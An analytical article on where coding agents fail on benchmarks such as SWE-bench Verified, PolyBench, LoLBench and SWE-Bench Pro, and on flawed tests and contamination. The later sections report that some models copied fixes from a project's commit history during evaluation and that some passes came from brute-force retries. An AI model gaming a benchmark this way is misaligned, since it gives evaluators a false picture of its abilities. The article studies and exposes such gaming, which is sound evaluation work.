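The two studies seem to disagree. Idea errors make up 81% of o3-mini's labels in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, but in *Idea First, Code Later*, 81% of failures remained after the models received a correct algorithm.

The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. A wrong algorithm hides any trouble the model would have had coding the right one, so a model can fail because of its idea and, once someone corrects the idea, fail again because of its code. The medallists would classify that case as an idea error, but in the intervention it would count as an implementation failure.

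The choice of models also matters. The average for the 19 models includes several that solved fewer than one problem in ten without a plan and might have struggled to code any difficult algorithm. The expert's plan removed about half of GPT-5's failures but only a quarter of o3's, which fell from 40 to 30. The medallists called implementation a strength of o3-mini because it made fewer implementation errors than humans of similar rating, but it might still have failed to code many of the algorithms it never came up with.

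Differences between models cannot be the whole explanation, because the two methods also give different results for the same two models, GPT-5 and R1. Of their ten programs that failed in the expert's sample, seven had an incorrect plan. Across all 83 problems, the expert's plans reduced their combined failures by only 29%, from 86 to 61. The samples differ and ten failures are very few, but one would expect a gap in this direction if many failing programs still had another fault after the first was fixed, or if the expert's plans are hard to follow.

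On this evidence, the first error in a stronger reasoning model's program is more often in the algorithm than in the code, but correcting the algorithm would fix fewer programs than the error labels suggest. A better algorithm could fix at most 105 of o3-mini's 125 failures (84%), and would fix all 105 only if o3-mini then coded every one correctly. Giving o3-mini a correct plan for each of those problems would show how many it can then solve, but neither study combined the two methods this way.

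## Tracing where coding agents go wrong on SWE-bench

A coding agent has to find the code responsible for a bug before it can fix it, so it can go wrong much earlier than a model solving a contest problem. The agent's trajectory shows which files it opened, which functions it saw and what it changed. Researchers usually compare these actions with the reference patch to judge whether the agent was working in the right place.

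In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 16,758 trajectories with a method called TrajEval. The trajectories come from GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models with 8 to 480 billion parameters. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. The seven models ran in three harnesses: SWE-Agent and OpenHands, which provide special tools for viewing and editing files, and LiveSWEAgent, which provides only a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 SWE-bench tasks that people have checked, and PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

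### Search, read and edit

TrajEval divides an agent's work into search (opening files), read (viewing functions) and edit (changing functions). A file or function is relevant if the reference patch changes it. In SWE-bench Verified, the average reference patch changes 1.4 files and 2.1 functions. TrajEval measures precision (the share of the files or functions the agent reached that are relevant) and recall (the share of the relevant files or functions that the agent reached) at each stage.

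In SWE-Agent, search recall averaged 0.78 and search precision 0.12, so the agents opened most of the relevant files along with many others. Low precision is not necessarily a fault, since programmers also read a lot of code they don't change. Kim and colleagues therefore classify each failure by recall alone, assigning it to the first stage where recall falls below 0.5.

| Outcome | Search recall | Read recall | Edit recall |
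|---|---|---|---|
| Search failure | below 0.5 | any | any |
| Read failure | 0.5 or more | below 0.5 | any |
| Edit-target failure (wrong place edited) | 0.5 or more | 0.5 or more | below 0.5 |
| Edit-quality failure (right place, wrong fix) | 0.5 or more | 0.5 or more | 0.5 or more |

Suppose the reference patch changes three functions in two files. An agent opens ten files, including both relevant ones, so its search recall is 1 and its search precision is 0.2. It reads two of the three relevant functions (read recall 0.67) and edits one of them (edit recall 0.33). If its patch fails the tests, this is an edit-target failure, because the agent saw most of the relevant code but edited too little of it.

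If the agent had edited two of the three functions, the same method would record an edit-quality failure, even though the patch left one function untouched. "Editing the right functions" therefore means editing at least half of them. Edits that the agent later undid also count, because TrajEval collects edits from the whole trajectory.

### Where the failures fall

The table shows how the failures in SWE-Agent on SWE-bench Verified divide among the four outcomes.

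| Model | Pass rate | Search | Read | Edit-target | Edit-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 61.2% | 9.1% | 10.7% | 13.4% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 8.6% | 8.0% | 14.2% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 52.6% | 11.7% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.0% | 17.7% | 7.2% | 10.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 25.7% | 9.4% | 27.3% | 37.6% |
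| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 41.1% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 45.5% |

For the five stronger models, between 64.7% and 69.1% of failures came after the agent had edited the right functions. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers GPT-5's figure from 68.1% to 55.8%, but these edit-quality failures remain the largest group for all five models. Some of the patches in this group may be correct, because some SWE-bench tests are flawed.

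The two weakest models more often failed early. The table probably understates this for Qwen3-8B, because it leaves out about 180 of the model's 434 failures. Kim and colleagues excluded trajectories that ended before the agent produced usable records of its reading or editing, and many of those were presumably early failures.

On PolyBench, the pattern changes even for GPT-5:

| GPT-5's failures | Search | Read | Edit-target | Edit-quality |
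|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified** | | | | |
| SWE-Agent | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |
| OpenHands | 11.4% | 3.2% | 17.7% | 67.7% |
| LiveSWEAgent | 5.1% | 11.9% | 15.3% | 67.6% |
| **PolyBench Verified** | | | | |
| SWE-Agent | 18.8% | 41.3% | 8.7% | 31.2% |
| OpenHands | 19.8% | 36.6% | 9.9% | 33.7% |
| LiveSWEAgent | 16.7% | 54.8% | 4.6% | 23.8% |

With SWE-Agent, edit-quality failures fell from 68.1% of GPT-5's failures on SWE-bench Verified to 31.2% on PolyBench, mainly because read failures rose from 7 to 86. As a share of all tasks, edit-quality failures were about as common on both benchmarks, at 22% on SWE-bench Verified (111 of 500) and 17% on PolyBench (65 of 382). The lower share of failures is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 wrote better patches on PolyBench, especially since many attempts failed too early to show whether its patch would have been correct.

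PolyBench's reference patches are only slightly larger, averaging 1.6 files and 2.4 functions, so their size can't explain the change. Kim and colleagues suggest that projects in several languages are harder to search. Part of the rise in read failures could also come from measurement error. To calculate read recall, software must recognise functions in the text shown to the agent, and they acknowledge that their backup method for this can miss nested functions and other complex code.

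The choice of harness made little difference for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified but mattered much more for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Qwen3-Coder-480B's edit-quality share fell from 66.8% in SWE-Agent to 39.5% in LiveSWEAgent, while its read failures rose from 10.7% to 40.3%. A model's failure profile in one harness may therefore not carry over to another.

### After the agent reaches the right code

Kim and colleagues next sorted the 914 edit-quality failures from SWE-Agent on SWE-bench Verified. A program categorized them by three measurements: how many of the lines the reference patch deleted appeared in the agent's edits, how much of the added code matched, and how many times the agent edited a relevant file.

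| Category | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherence collapse** | **363** | **39.7%** |
| Repeated edits that do not converge | 266 | 29.1% |
| Nearly correct fix, later overwritten or broken | 97 | 10.6% |
| **Semantic error (wrong logic in the fix)** | **302** | **33.0%** |
| **Wrong function in the right file** | **161** | **17.6%** |
| **Incomplete fix or missing edge case** | **72** | **7.9%** |
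| **No edit to a relevant file** | **16** | **1.8%** |

"Coherence collapse" is their term for an agent that reaches the correct code and then goes wrong. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to fix a text field in the web framework Django that tried to enforce a maximum length even when none was set. At step 34, it made exactly the change in the reference patch. At step 48, it made the same change again by replacing a larger block of text, and accidentally deleted a neighbouring line that the field needed. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

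In one example of repeated edits, GPT-5 had to correct how Django interprets two-digit years in dates. It tried to edit the right file four times, but two attempts failed because its earlier edits had changed the text it was trying to replace. It then submitted a change to an unrelated file instead.

The evidence is much stronger for the overwritten fixes than for the repeated edits. Kim and colleagues describe the repeated edits as cases where no edit survives into the final patch, but their sorting rule requires only three or more edits that bear little resemblance to the reference patch. An agent that steadily developed one wrong idea over three edits would get the same label. The rule also helps explain why this category grows from 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of trajectories to 52.9% in the longest, since an agent has more chances to make a third edit in a longer trajectory.

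Overwritten fixes stay at 10–11% regardless of trajectory length, so long sessions don't seem to cause them. For these 97 cases, Kim and colleagues compared the agent's best intermediate edit with the reference patch. Five edits were identical to the patch apart from spacing, 25 were close matches, 66 matched in part and one was different. The 30 identical or close matches are 3.3% of the 914 edit-quality failures and 1.9% of all the failures classified for this harness and benchmark.

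The edit-quality failures include the category "wrong function in the right file", even though the agent supposedly edited the right functions in all of them. This category is the default for failures that fit no other rule, so its label may be inaccurate. If all 161 failures in it were edits to the wrong function, the edit-quality share would fall from 57% to 47% across the seven models and from 68% to 54% for GPT-5.

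One of the researchers labelled 100 of the 914 failures without seeing the program's labels. The researcher's labels matched the program's in 77% of cases with all six categories (kappa = 0.68) and in 90% when the categories were merged into three (kappa = 0.80). In all ten disagreements at the three-category level, the researcher labelled the failure as coherence collapse and the program did not. The program may therefore undercount coherence collapse, though the researcher used the same definitions.

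### Testing the diagnosis

If agents sometimes destroy a correct fix, restoring it should turn the failure into a pass. Kim and colleagues ran SWE-bench's tests on the five intermediate edits that were identical to the reference patch, and all five passed. A copy of the reference patch ought to pass, so the result mainly confirms that the team reconstructed the edits accurately and that these agents once had a correct solution.

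An agent would not necessarily know which version to keep. Kim and colleagues propose saving any edit that passes the tests, but an agent working on SWE-bench can't see the tests that expose the bug, and in ordinary work those tests may not exist yet. Running tests after every edit would also multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40. Even if saving edits this way turned all 30 of the strongest cases into passes, the average pass rate of the seven models would rise by only 0.9 percentage points (30 of 3,500 attempts).

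*Termination Lag* (2026) provides an independent check, using the benchmark's tests instead of similarity to the reference patch to judge whether the patch was correct at different points in a run. Of the runs that reached a correct patch, 61–96% kept it to the end, depending on the agent and benchmark, and 1–8% broke it and finished with an incorrect one. In the rest, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it. If an agent found a correct patch on 70 of 100 tasks, losing 8% of those patches would add five or six failures, about a sixth of its total, and losing 1% would add less than one. Overwriting a correct patch therefore causes some failures, but a fairly small share of them.

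In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues helped GPT-5 find the right files. Whenever it opened a file that the reference patch changes, it received a message confirming that the file was relevant. GPT-5's pass rate in SWE-Agent rose by 4.6 percentage points from 66.0% (p < 0.001). Without this help, GPT-5 had already opened at least one relevant file in 490 of the 500 tasks, so it evidently does not always recognise a relevant file when it opens one. TrajEval's search recall does not measure whether the model recognises the files it opens as relevant.

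The gain amounts to about 14% of GPT-5's failures. Confirming the location left the great majority of failures in place, which fits the finding that most come later. But the experiment does not test whether agents overwrite good fixes, and the message depends on the reference patch, which doesn't exist for a new bug.

Kim and colleagues therefore tried a version without the reference patch, treating a file as relevant if at least three of the other six models had opened it while working on the same task. GPT-5's pass rate rose from 66.0% to 69.0%. It solved 39 tasks that it had failed before and failed 24 that it had solved. If the messages had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time (p = 0.08), so the result is suggestive at best. Only about half of the files chosen this way were in the reference patch, and wrong confirmations may have misled GPT-5 on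 some of the 24 tasks it newly failed. The method also requires several other models to attempt each task first.

### Changing the model and the harness

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (September 2026), Fan, Zhang and colleagues used a model judge instead of fixed thresholds. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and the 128-billion-parameter Mistral-Medium-3.5 on SWE-bench Verified. They built their own harness so that they could change one part at a time.

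For each failed attempt, the judge (GPT-5.5) received the issue, the files changed by the reference patch, the agent's patch and the last part of the trajectory. It classified each failure by the earliest stage that the agent had not completed correctly: finding the file, finding the right lines, writing the patch, or checking it. All the models in the table could plan their work and had tools for reading, searching and editing files, except in the last column, where Mistral had to do this through the command line.

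| First failed stage | Nemotron-3 30B | Nemotron-3 120B | Nemotron-3 550B | Mistral | Mistral, command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the file | 56.3% | 44.3% | 16.4% | 16.0% | 41.4% |
| Finding the lines | 9.1% | 8.9% | 11.7% | 16.7% | 9.2% |
| Writing the patch | 32.4% | 44.6% | 64.9% | 60.3% | 45.4% |
| Checking the patch | 2.1% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.0% |
| Failed tasks (of 500) | 374 | 280 | 171 | 157 | 273 |

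The smallest Nemotron model failed most often at finding the file, and the largest at writing the patch. This shift came mainly from file-finding failures, which fell from about 211 to 28. Patch-writing failures hardly changed, with about 121 for the 30B model, 125 for the 120B and 111 for the 550B.

The larger model was nevertheless better at writing patches, but this was again masked, because it got far enough to write one much more often. About 255 of the 30B model's attempts got past the two localisation stages, and 47% of those then failed at writing the patch. About 452 of the 550B model's attempts got that far, and 25% of those failed.

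For the two strongest models in the study, 60–65% of failures occurred at patch writing, which is close to the edit-quality shares that Kim and colleagues found for stronger models. The two studies used different models, harnesses and labelling methods, so their agreement is good evidence that writing a correct patch is the main difficulty for stronger models on SWE-bench Verified. It is weaker evidence for the exact percentages, because people checked only 50 of the judge's stage labels and the prompt did not include the reference patch itself, which would have shown which lines to change.

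The harness can matter a lot for some models. When agents had only the command line and no file tools, Mistral's pass rate fell from 68.6% to 45.4%, and its file-finding failures rose from about 25 to 113. But the 550B Nemotron model's pass rate rose slightly, from 65.8% to 69.4%, and its failure profile changed little.

An agent can fail at the file-finding stage because it stopped early rather than because it searched badly. When Fan and colleagues removed the planning feature, the share of the 30B model's failures at this stage rose to 73.8%. Half of its runs lasted about five turns or fewer, and 68.6% of all runs ended without an edit. The judge had to name the earliest unfinished stage, so an agent that stopped early would usually count as having failed to find the file. Telling that agent where to look might not help much if it still stops early.

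### When the change spans 65 files

Even the best agents in another September 2026 study, *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), had trouble finding all the code that needed to change. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 29 software systems that average 2.4 million lines of code, including Python and the server-management system Kubernetes. The agent receives a design proposal written by the project's community, averaging 5,000 words, instead of a bug report. The reference changes average about 5,500 lines in 65 files.

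Peng and colleagues tested six models in five harnesses, which gave 28 working agents. Anthropic's Opus 5 did best, solving 14% of tasks in each of two harnesses. Of the 28 agents, 19 failed most often at finding the right code, and the other nine at editing it.

A LoLBench failure can count towards several stages. Peng and colleagues use fixed rules to detect signs such as a missed file or an untested change, and a model judge to identify misunderstandings and poor plans. They give strong evidence a weight of 1 and moderate evidence a weight of 0.6, then scale the weights so that each failed task counts once. A task with strong evidence of missed files and moderate evidence of missing tests would count as 0.625 of a localisation failure and 0.375 of a verification failure.

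On average, 30.9 of about 93 failures per agent were attributed to localisation and 25.3 to editing. Localisation was the most common stage of failure, but accounted for only about a third of the total. In almost all of the localisation failures (30.0), the agent reached some of the relevant files and modules but missed others.

In a further experiment, three agents received a file tree and a description of the programming interfaces, both taken from the reference solution. The share of tasks solved rose from 14% to 34% for Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, and from 1% to 17% for DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode. These large gains don't come only from knowing where to edit, because the interface description also settles design questions, such as which functions should exist and what they should accept. Even the best agent left 66% of tasks unsolved,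 so finding the code cannot be the only obstacle.

### Task size, harness or method

Change size probably explains much of the difference between LoLBench and SWE-bench. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of finding each relevant file, independently of the others. It would find both files of a two-file change 96% of the time, but all 65 files of a larger change only 27% of the time. The same search ability would therefore look like a minor weakness on SWE-bench and the main weakness on LoLBench. The type of task also differs. A bug report often contains an error message or function name that the agent can search for, whereas LoLBench proposals name only 7.3% of the classes that the reference solution changes, compared with 15.9% for SWE-bench Verified.

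The methods also contribute to the difference. TrajEval requires an agent to reach only half of the relevant code at each stage, whereas Peng and colleagues treat editing only part of the reference set of files as a sign of failed localisation. If an agent opened and edited 40 of 65 relevant files, and a similar proportion of the functions, TrajEval would record an edit-quality failure, while LoLBench would count the attempt at least partly as a localisation failure. With so many files to edit, most failed attempts probably miss some and would be counted the same way in LoLBench.

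But a more lenient rule would not eliminate localisation failures. Across the LoLBench agents, the average share of relevant functions edited ranged from 20.8% to 53.4%, so most agents would often fall below TrajEval's threshold of one half. They inspected more, with averages of 31.9% to 83.1%, so some of these attempts would count as edit-target failures, in which the agent saw the code but did not change it.

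The harness can also change which stage causes the most failures. For the model GLM-5.2, editing was the largest source of failure in Claude Code (31.7 failures, against 25.9 for localisation), but in Codex it was localisation, by a wide margin (42.1, against 25.2 for editing). Part of this change comes from how LoLBench divides each failure among stages. GLM-5.2 had about ten fewer failures attributed to misunderstanding and planning in Codex, and those had to be attributed to other stages. The judge also has instructions to be less confident when a harness hides the model's reasoning, so a difference in what the logs contain could look like a difference in what the agent did.

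Harness differences can't explain the whole contrast between the benchmarks, because GPT-5's edit-quality share on SWE-bench Verified was almost the same in all three harnesses that Kim and colleagues tested. Patch size alone may not be enough to explain it either, since GPT-5's profile changed on PolyBench although the patches there were hardly larger. Running TrajEval on LoLBench's trajectories would help to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the labelling method.

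### Valid fixes in other places

The main objection to all these comparisons is that a bug can have more than one correct fix. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) describes such a case in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The reference patch changes a function that converts fractions to polynomials, but an agent in SWE-Agent solved the problem by changing how the library divides polynomials. If an agent chose a workable approach like this but made a mistake in the code, TrajEval could record a localisation failure.

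The objection is less damaging to TrajEval's main result than it might seem. Kim and colleagues classify only failed attempts, and a valid fix in another place normally passes the tests, so it isn't counted. The objection mostly concerns attempts where the agent chose a reasonable place to edit but got the code wrong. Reclassifying these would move failures from localisation to edit quality, which would strengthen the finding for SWE-bench Verified but weaken the findings for PolyBench and LoLBench, where early-stage failures are more prominent. The objection applies particularly to LoLBench, because a change to 65 files leaves many more design choices than a small bug fix.

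Kim and colleagues answer the objection with data on how often successful agents agree. At least two models solved each of 350 tasks. In all 350, the successful models had at least one edited function in common, and in 93.7% they edited exactly the same functions. This is reassuring for those tasks, but they are the easier ones. Tasks that only one model or none solved lack a second successful patch to compare, and these harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. The models also come from only two families, so they may share habits that a wider group would not.

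Kim and colleagues also found that 8.6% of successful attempts had an edit recall below 0.8 against the reference patch, including some that fixed the bug with entirely different code.

*From Finding to Fixing* (2026) seems to find much less agreement. When a model produced at least two successful patches for the same SWE-bench Verified bug, the patches changed different lines in 39.3% of cases. Both results can be true, because two patches can change different lines of the same function. Comparing functions is therefore less strict than comparing lines, but a function-based score has little to measure in the 8.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks where the reference patch changes nothing inside an existing function.

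Adding more code to the reference does not solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues added functions that call the changed ones or are called by them, along with their files, the reference contained nearly 12 times as many files. Recall fell sharply because agents seldom open all of them, and 4,379 attempts moved into the search-failure category. It would be better to collect several correct patches for each bug and compare the agent with the closest one.

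*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 tasks that the convergence data can't cover. None of 19 agents had solved them, although the reference patches were simple. The best agents found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. In most cases, they either fixed the symptom instead of the root cause or misjudged how much to change. One failure came from abandoning a correct fix partway through.

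One of these bugs was in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On certain Macs, a figure's resolution doubled each time someone saved and reloaded it. The reference patch corrects the saved data with a three-line change, but the agent adjusted the resolution in four files that display the figure. Judged against the reference patch, the agent edited the wrong place, but it did so because it misunderstood the cause of the bug, not because it failed to find the file that needed changing. Some edit-target failures may happen this way, and a better search tool would do little to prevent them.

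## Failures and passes that the benchmark itself causes

The tests that decide whether an agent's fix passes can be wrong. They can reject correct code (a false failure) or accept faulty or incomplete code (a false pass). False failures add mistakes the model never made to its failure profile, and false passes leave real mistakes out.

### Correct fixes that SWE-bench Verified rejects

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove SWE-bench's unfair tasks. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 remained. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examines whether the remaining failures come from the models or the tasks.

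The audit covered 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Main flaw | Problems | Share of the 138 |
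|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests of features that nobody requested | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |
| **All flawed problems** | **82** | **59.4%** |

Overly strict tests accept only solutions written in a particular way. One task comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The task asks for diagrams that take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original developers did part of this in a new function called `get_annotation`. The test file imports that function by name, but the task description never gives the name. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function gets an import error, and the tests in that file never run.

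Someone who labels this failure by its symptom would probably record a missing function or a bad import, although the agent's code may contain neither mistake.

One SymPy task, for example, tests features that its description doesn't request. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p, and the description reports only that it overlooks zero as an answer. But the developers fixed three bugs in the same change, and the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported bug and then failed the tests for the other two. A labeller who compared such a patch with the reference patch could easily call it an incomplete fix.

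The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share may be higher, because the audit left out the other 362 problems. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests evidently accept at least one solution, but may also accept incorrect ones.

### How much of a failure profile could be false

GPT-5 failed 170 of the 500 tasks in SWE-Agent, according to the TrajEval results. The 82 flawed tasks could therefore account for up to 48% of its failures. This upper bound combines figures from two separate studies, neither of which makes the calculation, and it depends on three assumptions:

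- GPT-5 failed all 82 flawed tasks.
- Its code was right every time, so the flaw alone caused the failure.
- None of the other 362 tasks rejects correct code.

GPT-5 probably solved some of the flawed tasks. A later model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If those 31 are all among the 82, and GPT-5 solved them too, the bound falls to 51 failures, or 30%. Some of the remaining patches were presumably wrong, because a flawed test can also reject bad code.

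False failures would also change the failure profile. An agent with a correct fix has normally edited the right functions, so TrajEval would usually record a false failure as an edit-quality failure (right place, wrong fix). Kim and colleagues classified 163 of GPT-5's 170 failures. The table shows what would remain if every false failure had been recorded as an edit-quality failure.

| GPT-5's remaining failures | Search | Read | Edit-target | Edit-quality |
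|---|---|---|---|---|
| As classified | 11 | 7 | 34 | 111 |
| Without 51 false failures | 11 | 7 | 34 | 60 |
| Without 82 false failures | 11 | 7 | 34 | 29 |

Edit-quality failures remain the largest group unless more than 77 of them are false. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that GPT-5 usually reached the right code before failing, but the number of bad patches could be much lower than the profile shows. Some false failures would fall into other groups. If the reference patch changes extra functions to fix bugs that the description leaves out, an agent that fixes only the described bug may count as having edited too little of the right code.

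As models improve, flawed tasks make up a larger share of failures, because the flawed tasks remain while other failures become rarer. A model that passes 80.9% of the benchmark fails about 96 tasks, and under the same assumptions, flawed tasks could account for up to 86% of those failures. Error categories for such a model would be nearly meaningless unless someone first checked the tasks for flaws.

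### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In its February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. It published the results after mid-June 2026, by which time the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

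The audit had three steps:

1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding project, which helped them distinguish a missing requirement from one that a programmer could infer from nearby code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, which put the number of broken tasks at 200 (27.4% of the benchmark).
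3. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the reference patch before looking at the automated analysis. They counted 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two counts. The flaws fall mainly into four categories:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the code that the prompt does not state | False failure |
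| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits requirements that the tests check and nobody could reasonably infer | False failure |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt contradicts the tests or points to the wrong behaviour | False failure |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests barely check the requested feature | False pass |

The Decoder gives an example of a misleading prompt from the OpenLibrary project. The prompt specifies a single space, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

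The categories chosen by the engineers and the agent review overlapped in 74% of cases. Some of that overlap may be due to chance, and the engineers often chose several categories for one task, which makes a match more likely. The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. That category was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent review.

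Naming a category also means choosing whether to blame the prompt or the tests. In February, OpenAI attributed the SymPy task's flaw to tests that were too wide. In the later audit, it renamed that category "underspecified prompts". Both names describe the same mismatch between prompt and tests, and changing either the prompt or the tests would remove it.

Both counts omit any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may have been better at finding tests that reject correct code than tests that accept incorrect code.

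An earlier audit avoided this problem by choosing 100 tasks at random. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, reports that lenient tests were a common flaw. It draws on analyses by Claude, so it has the usual weaknesses of a model judge, but one of its examples is easy to check by hand. In Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the developers had mistakenly made the condition "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". They later corrected it, but the benchmark took its tests from the earlier version. One test checks the number 3 against the list 5, 3.14159, 4. The condition should be true because 3 is not in the list, but the test expects false, so it fails a correct program and passes one that repeats the original bug.

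OpenAI attributes many of the flaws to the way both benchmarks reuse old changes from GitHub. Developers wrote the tests that came with those changes to check their own code, often after a long discussion that the task description leaves out. The tests work well for the original change but can wrongly fail other solutions. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, named no replacement, and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

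### When a simulated user leaves something out

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a different source of false failures. The benchmark, published in June, turns 75 existing tasks into conversations. A language model plays a software developer who starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and reveals further requirements one at a time. The final tests are unchanged. Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had all the instructions at the start and 26.7% in conversation. GPT-5.5 solved 48.0% and 24.7%.

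The researchers audited 287 failed trajectories from five models. GPT-5.5 judged each one against five labels and could apply more than one. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and misinterpretations about 14%. About 12% were "missing user requirement", meaning the agent never received a requirement it needed.

Raghavendra and colleagues regard these as likely false failures, because the simulated user should have revealed the requirement. This category accounts for 12% of the labels. If every audited failure received at least one label, at least 12% of failures had this one, and the share would be higher if many had several. A failure with this label could also contain a real bug, in which case revealing the requirement would not have been enough for the code to pass.

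The label may also cover some mistakes by the agent. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the user's first correction, before the user could mention the remaining requirements. These cases fit the label's definition because the agent never received those requirements, but it missed them because it stopped too soon. To separate the two cases, a labeller would have to check who ended the conversation.

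Even so, such a label is useful. If a taxonomy contains only model mistakes, a judge has to classify every benchmark fault as one of them. Without "missing user requirement", the judge might have called many of these failures misinterpretations, which would have made the agents look worse at understanding instructions.

How the simulated user behaves also affects the pass rate. When the researchers replaced their demanding developer with a neutral one who gave requirements when asked, Opus 4.8's pass rate rose from 22.7% to 29.3% and GPT-5.5's from 25.3% to 29.3%, gains of only five and three tasks out of 75.

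### Incomplete fixes that pass

False passes are harder to find, because researchers who study errors normally start with the failures. Low test coverage is one cause of false passes. A SWE-Bench Pro task from NodeBB, a program for running online forums, requires a way to register with an invitation and no email address. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, both relevant tests still supply an email address, so an agent could pass without adding the requested feature.

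The engineers in OpenAI's audit counted 69 tasks whose main flaw was low test coverage. A model that passes 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro passes about 587 tasks. If it passed all 69 of the low-coverage tasks with incomplete solutions, about 12% of its passes would be false. The real figure is probably lower, since a model can write a complete solution even when the tests don't require one.

### Solutions recalled or copied

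A model may also pass because its training data included the answer, a problem called contamination. SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, and developers often train models on public code.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks. In one of them, the tests require a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django had added a setting of that name "around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did introduce it in version 4.1. The model's training data had apparently included the project's later history.

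To test for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the reference patch and the tests, and in cases of strong contamination a model judge checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the reference patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Given only the identifier of a task that changed the rule for valid usernames, Gemini returned the exact new rule and the line numbers of the change. Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word.

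OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could recall, and a model that can recite a patch when questioned may not use it when solving the task. The 31 solved tasks are more direct evidence that contamination affects scores, although a model could sometimes guess a hidden requirement.

Contamination and flawed tests can interact. On the Pylint task, a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` passes, while one that has never seen the project may write equally good code and fail. The resulting import error in the second model's failure profile can look like a coding weakness, even though the difference comes from what the two models saw during training.

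While working on a task, an agent can also find and use information it was not meant to have, which NIST, the US standards institute, calls "solution contamination". Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index because it found that some models had copied the fix from the project's commit history, the record of all changes to its code. After the firm replaced the benchmark, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73. The new benchmark also has different tasks, so copying may explain only part of the shift.

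An agent has to run a command to look up the fix in the commit history, and the trajectory would normally show that command. If the model recalls the fix from training, the trajectory contains no evidence of this unless the recall appears in the model's reasoning.

### Passes reached by accident

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for passes in which the agent seemed to reach a working patch by luck. They examined eight models in OpenHands on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks, each with at least five passing trajectories. They classed 122 of 1,136 passing trajectories (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes".

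The method sorts an agent's actions into exploring, editing, checking and bookkeeping. It merges several other successful trajectories for the same task into a map, then compares the agent's trajectory with it. A trajectory scores well if it includes the same steps as the map and moves in a sensible order from exploring to editing to checking. It loses points for backtracking and for repeating failed actions. A pass that scores below 47 out of 100 is a Lucky Pass.

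| Type of Lucky Pass | Number | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | Repeated similar attempts until one worked |
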